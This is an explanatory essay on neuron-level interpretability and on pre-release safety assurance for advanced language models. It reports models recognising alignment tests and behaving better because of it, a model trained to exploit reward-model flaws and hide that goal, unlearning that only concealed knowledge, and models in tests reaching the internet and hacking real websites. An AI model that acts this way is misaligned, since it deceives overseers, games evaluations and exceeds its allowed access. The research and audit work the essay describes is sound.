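In the first test, the researchers silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations each time the model processed a token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mostly on a fairly small share of its expert neurons for any given token. It does not show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because different neurons are strongly active on different tokens. The result is useful to an analyst because descriptions fit strong activations best.

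A 2.9% rise in loss may be less trivial than it sounds. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability given to the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. But some loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly. If the unavoidable part were 1.7, silencing the weak activations would have increased the avoidable part by about a fifth. Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies here, since a small change in loss can correspond to a lot of training. The test also measures how much the model's predictions depend on its weak activations, not whether anyone can understand the strong ones.

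The second test measured how many different things each neuron does. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drove a neuron in various contexts and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Modes are a better way to define a neuron's job than whether the texts look alike to a person, because they depend on what the network does with the neuron. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

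AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers used these descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second AI model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired.
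- **Writing new text.** An AI model used the description to write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The detection result is the easiest to overrate. Suppose a neuron is described as firing on mentions of Colorado. Random text mostly has nothing to do with Colorado, so a judge could get a high score even if the neuron fired on any American state. A harder comparison would include passages about Utah. The score also does not show how reliable the predictions would be in ordinary use, where most neurons seldom fire. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would identify 95 of the 100 but also wrongly pick out 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be correct.

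Simulation is more demanding, because a vague description cannot supply the right value for each token. A score of 73% shows that the descriptions contain a good deal of accurate detail but leave something out. The new passages are strong evidence of a different kind, because the writer had to extend the description to text the neuron had never been tested on. But even if a passage about Colorado makes the Colorado neuron fire very strongly, other things might too.

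This claim is much easier to check than "neural networks are already clean" because it specifies a system, a task and a test. It is less clear who the descriptions are for, since AI agents wrote them and another AI model used them. Using AI this way is reasonable in a network with so many neurons, and people can read the results, but the experiments do not measure how well people predict a model's behaviour using the descriptions.

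### Support from outside Goodfire

Later in November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows programme, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They studied how a neuron affects the model's output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it fire. Each layer of a language model adds to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern of numbers multiplied by its activation, so the activation changes only how much of that pattern is added or subtracted.

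One of their examples comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Transluce's researchers found the cause of the error about 9.11. A neuron fired on a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on another about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases it made the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, which have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of the inputs that activated it did not mention John.

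In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This makes a computation much easier to follow through the model than it would be if an analyst had to learn a new code for each layer.

Shone and Dunlap put the outputs into words with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which concepts a pattern in the middle of a model stands for. The J-lens averages measurements over many tokens, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in the October *Circuits Updates* that some tokens give very noisy measurements that distort this average. They also described an improved version of the tool. Some of Shone and Dunlap's labels may therefore be wrong, although their experiments on the model did not depend entirely on the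 labels.

The results for facts were more mixed. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an analyst could still interpret them, but she would have to find a whole group.

The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares neurons with other methods on practical tasks, as researchers had done with sparse autoencoders the year before. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These are respectable results given that neurons need no extra training or labels, but a company with labelled examples of harmful text would still do better to train a classifier.

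Neurons were also useful for finding hidden behaviour in models. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning, which helped an auditor find secret triggers, emergent misalignment and traits acquired through subliminal learning. A method that works from the weights is useful for subliminal learning because people cannot detect it by reading the training data. However, the researchers had planted the behaviours themselves, and naturally occurring faults may leave fainter traces.

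They used the same approach to check "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. The models they examined were supposed to have forgotten facts about cyberattacks, and did badly on tests of those facts. But most of the methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, which test scores alone could not have shown.

### Which texts and which models

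A description of a neuron can cover only the texts used to produce it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls the choice of texts critical, because people want to understand models partly to predict their behavior in unfamiliar situations. A neuron might respond to Colorado in ordinary web pages and to something different in a message designed to get around a model's safety training. If the sample contains no such message, the description will be only "Colorado", and more samples of the same kind will keep confirming it. Researchers found in 2021 that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

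The post proposes trying texts likely to cause trouble, including nonsense, malicious prompts, the instructions that developers give their models, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells people more about what a model will do than the prompt does. By that standard, a neuron labelled "Colorado" adds little if the prompt is plainly about Colorado, while the John neuron adds more because nothing in its inputs obviously points to the name.

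The choice of model matters as well. Goodfire's silencing result came from one model, and a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group kept Goodfire's 2.9% limit on the rise in loss and worked out how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it. Here are the results for dense models, which have no separate experts:

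| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number an analyst would have to consider for each token still rose about 20-fold. Some of this may come from the limit itself, because larger models start with a lower loss and 2.9% of it is a smaller amount, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase.

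All the Gemma models also needed a far larger share than the 7.8% of expert neurons that Goodfire kept. This is partly because Goodfire left untouched the expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted this expert too, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%.

The router may also make expert neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly programming code to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialise in details of code, although the router did much of the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group used a standard clustering program instead of the router to divide the tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry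 over.

The title of the group's paper goes further than its evidence. The group counted how many neurons a model needs but did not try to interpret them, so all 286,000 could still have clear meanings. The group plans to test the 90% figure directly in a later study. Nobody outside Goodfire seems to have checked that figure yet, although Shone and Dunlap's results make it more plausible.

### Readable parts and an understood whole

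Critics of the essay mostly accept that single neurons may be more readable than people thought, but doubt that this changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford said it amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

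Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they describe different quantities. Cammarata's figure is the share of poles with an identifiable main function, and Hilton's is a judgement about how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. There is no agreed way to measure how much can be explained, so Hilton's number is best read as "almost nothing". Potts's description fits the essay better than the companion paper, which came out three weeks after his description and reported several experiments.

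Someone can know what each part of a model represents without knowing how the parts work together. Suppose a lender's model has one neuron that fires exactly when an applicant has missed a payment and another that fires exactly when she has a large debt. The neurons can be on or off in four combinations, and the model could refuse or approve the applicant for each one, so 2⁴ = 16 different rules are consistent with what the neurons represent. An analyst can find the right rule by following the connections or by trying all four combinations, but with 20 neurons there are more than a million combinations to try.

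The number of neurons is a problem by itself. Ten-word descriptions of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one token would take about 200 hours to read at 238 words a minute. An analyst would not normally read them all, since most have little to do with her question. Researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that small circuits of neurons can reproduce a particular behaviour, but each circuit covers only one behaviour, and a different search may find a different circuit.

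A complete list of neuron descriptions would still leave out a language model's attention layers, which move information from one token to another and do not contain neurons of this kind. The 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also all add their outputs to the same residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers per token. At most 4,096 patterns can fit there without overlap, so many of the outputs must overlap even if each neuron is easy to interpret on its own. Superposition could therefore be a good description of the residual stream even if it is a poor explanation of what single neurons do. Cammarata says that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that what he reports is not a full solution.

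According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a complete account of a model, which meant breaking it down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or detecting misaligned intentions that it does not put into words. One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

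Some tools put a model's activations into words, without relying on single neurons or sparse autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe a set of activations and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output did not mention this. Training rewards the pair only for rebuilding the activations accurately, so the descriptions can be false, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents with this tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

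A narrow question is still much easier to answer than a general one. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's language model takes account of an applicant's district. The regulator could look for neurons related to districts, silence them and see whether any decisions change. If some do, and silencing unrelated neurons doesn't have the same effect, that is good evidence that the model uses the district. If none do, the regulator has learned much less, because the model might get the district from other neurons, or from a postcode or school that nobody thought to look for.

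## How much understanding is needed before an advanced model is released

A developer about to release an advanced language model has to worry about harmful behaviour that nobody has thought of, in situations that no test covers. Unlike a regulator who suspects that a lender's model uses an applicant's district, the developer does not know what to look for. The developer can test the model as widely as possible, but can rely on the results only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and some recent models can often tell when they are being tested.

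### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests may appear harmless during them and behave differently afterwards. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they have recognised a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

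Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests of this kind and sees no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the rate of misbehaviour in such situations should be below about 0.3%. But if the model classifies 960 of them as possible tests, and might behave better as a result, only the other 40 show how it behaves otherwise. Forty tests without misbehaviour give an upper limit of about 7%. Even this limit may be too low, because the situations in those 40 tests may also give the model little reason to misbehave.

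The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, or believe it and act as it would have anyway. It also matters whether a model brings up testing unprompted or can only tell a test from real use when asked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined both models' propensity and their ability to distinguish tests from real use, as part of testing whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research.

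The number of remarks a model makes about being tested is a poor measure of how often it suspects a test or how it reasons about one. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such remarks than for Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed this mostly to the newer model refusing more requests and wording its refusals differently. The count can therefore rise without much change in how the model reasons about tests, and it could fall because a model has stopped mentioning its suspicions.

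Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025, provides better evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

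Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic reduced this recognition by changing the model's activations. The basic method is to run the model on two contrasting prompts, one that suggests a test and one that doesn't, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference, *v*, is called a steering vector. During the alignment tests, researchers replace the model's activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

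where α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

The 8% does not predict how often the model would misbehave for ordinary users, because the tests are designed to provoke misbehaviour. Steering only partly removed the model's recognition that it was being tested, so the rate might be higher if that recognition were removed completely. It might also be lower, because changing a model's activations can have side effects, and DeepMind's team describes ruling them out as a core difficulty. One useful check is to subtract random vectors of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises just as much.

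Even so, the experiment gave Anthropic a good reason not to take the 0% at face value. The researchers ran it without understanding most of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

### How much developers should have to know

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much more than this. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he set the goal of interpretability reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He compares this to a brain scan that would look for tendencies to deceive or seek power and for weaknesses that users could exploit. He expects AI systems to be highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security, and considers it unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how they work.

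Amodei also wants developers to keep this scan separate from training. If they train a model until the scan looks clean, they may only teach it to produce clean scans, much as a student who has seen the exam questions can pass without knowing the subject. Training usually shapes a model's behaviour directly, so the same problem is a good reason to want evidence from inside the model even when its behaviour looks fine.

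Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods miss some of what a model represents and make errors about the rest, so finding no sign of deception does not prove there is none. A capable enough model might also learn to evade these methods. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, and recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

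The value of an extra check depends on whether it misses the same models as the others. If behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 40%, the two together would miss only 12% if their failures were independent. If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, the combination still misses 30%. Deception that doesn't show in a model's output may still show in its activations, so there is some reason to expect the two methods to fail on different models, but measuring the combined miss rate requires trying both on the same models.

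*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why a team no longer has explaining a whole network as its main goal. The team had been disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. One obstacle is self-repair, in which researchers disable one part of a network and other parts compensate, so removing a part doesn't reveal what it normally does. The team also wanted its research to be useful within about ten years, preferably sooner, in case very capable AI arrives within two to five years.

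The team now prefers to choose a concrete task on a current model as a proxy for a problem expected in future models, and to try the simplest methods first. Its main example is reducing test recognition in Sonnet 4.5. The team changed its approach largely because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. For months it had measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by comparing them with simple probes.

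Critics reply that this approach rewards anything that improves a score, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model better. The team agrees that this is a danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but fail against a model that deceives strategically. The team's remedy is to keep looking for differences between the task and the real problem. It also points out that some tasks require understanding, such as predicting what a small change to a prompt will do.

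That answers part of the criticism. But Amodei's scan is supposed to find problems nobody has thought of, and those can't be the subject of a concrete task. The team says attempts at a complete explanation remain one bet among several, but should also be tested on tasks.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks, like brains or the weather, are too complex to reduce to mechanisms that a person could follow. They say many years of trying have produced little of practical use. They recommend that researchers study models' internals by starting from broad patterns spread across many neurons, and then find out how those patterns relate to behaviour.

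The Sonnet 4.5 experiment gives them some support, because a steering vector is such a pattern and it worked without an explanation of the mechanism. Without that explanation, however, it is hard to be sure what the vector removed. A developer that only needs to know whether a test result is misleading may still reasonably settle for the vector.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, argues that standard safety training and attempts to provoke bad behaviour are not robust against a model that only pretends to be aligned. It says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to make up for this, and lists false confidence from partial understanding as a risk.

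### Searching for a planted objective

One way to test whether researchers can detect an unknown problem in a model is to plant one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the known flaws of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

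Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to draw it out. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that auditors need more than conversations with a model, but weaker evidence that they need interpretability. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so we can't tell how they would have done with the weights alone. All four teams also examined the same model, so three successes out of four do not mean that auditors would find 75% of hidden objectives. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to plant many different objectives. If auditors found all of 20 independently chosen objectives, researchers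 could be 95% confident that the auditors would miss fewer than about 14% of objectives like those. The auditors would also need to examine some models with nothing planted, because an auditor who reported a hidden objective in every model would get the same perfect score.

Written descriptions of activations and comparisons of neurons before and after finetuning have since helped with similar searches for faults, but researchers had planted those faults too. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

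Anthropic has also used internal measurements when assessing models for release. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was part of that model's pre-release audit. In 2026, descriptions of activations revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In these audits, internal evidence mainly helped people judge how far to trust the behavioural tests. This is useful, but Amodei's scan would have to do much more.

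### What Anthropic's risk report had to establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues that its models are safe enough when it cannot fully explain them. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. One main concern is that a misaligned model might deliberately cause a catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research, planting flaws in later models or copying itself out of the company's control.

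The report calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic set for the model. It adds that understanding a computation this fully might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Anthropic therefore often cannot check directly whether a computation is misaligned and has to argue from indirect evidence.

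Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, sets out the argument. It divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic's claims about them are:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
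|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing in many situations | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, appearing only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic also claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan harm without revealing it in their written reasoning. Together, the claims would imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rated the risk as low to allow for uncertainty. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

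Mowshowitz agrees that the risk from these models was probably low but finds much of the argument weak. He points out that a model could misbehave specifically when it is confident that nobody is testing it. He also doubts that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain widespread, undetected misalignment. The descriptions of activations partly reassure him about covert capabilities.

He is also sceptical that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only after problems at OpenAI prompted it to conduct a large review of past tests. Ordinary monitoring had failed, and preventing that failure would not have required any advance in interpretability.

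### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

METR (2026) had already questioned Anthropic's evidence in March, in a review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the assessment of its alignment.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

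The reason a model's risk is low matters because capabilities are likely to grow. Suppose one model could cause 10 units of harm in a catastrophe, in arbitrary units, but has only a 1% chance of being misaligned. If safeguards would prevent half the harm, its risk is 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.05. A second model has a 50% chance of being misaligned but could cause only 0.2 units of harm, so with the same safeguards its risk is also 0.05. If a successor to the second model could cause 10 units of harm and nothing else changed, the risk would rise to 2.5, or 50 times as much.

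METR's doubt about detecting a higher risk is a separate problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. Suppose also that aligned models pass the alignment tests 95% of the time and misaligned ones 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%. But if nine in ten misaligned models would recognise the tests and pass as often as aligned ones, the chance falls only to about 9%. Mowshowitz likewise says that evaluation awareness undermines the tests most when the model is dangerous.

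Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did not have the wider access that the company has since announced for independent evaluators. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

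METR had much more access when it examined another part of the report, on the risks of automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) draws on extensive private data. METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 had scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. A safety argument based on limited capabilities may not hold for long when capabilities change this quickly. The October review does not cover later models such as Mythos 5.2.

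METR's agreement therefore suggests that the July models were acceptable despite how little anyone could establish about their alignment, and is not evidence that developers understand their models well enough. Cotra (2026) describes a wider version of this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

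How much a developer needs to understand a model before releasing it depends on which factor in the risk calculation the developer relies on. If it argues that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, it needs thorough capability tests and evidence that the model is not deliberately underperforming on them. The model's written reasoning or measurements of its internals may help provide that evidence, even without a complete explanation of the model.

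Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, the developer has to rely on its alignment or on safeguards. A developer that relies on alignment needs evidence that holds even if the model suspects it is being tested. One reasonable requirement would be that independent auditors find nearly all the objectives planted in copies of the model, including those that affect its behaviour only when it believes nobody is testing it. The auditors would also have to raise few false alarms on copies with nothing planted. The auditing game run by Marks and colleagues is a start, but it involved one planted objective in a much less capable model.
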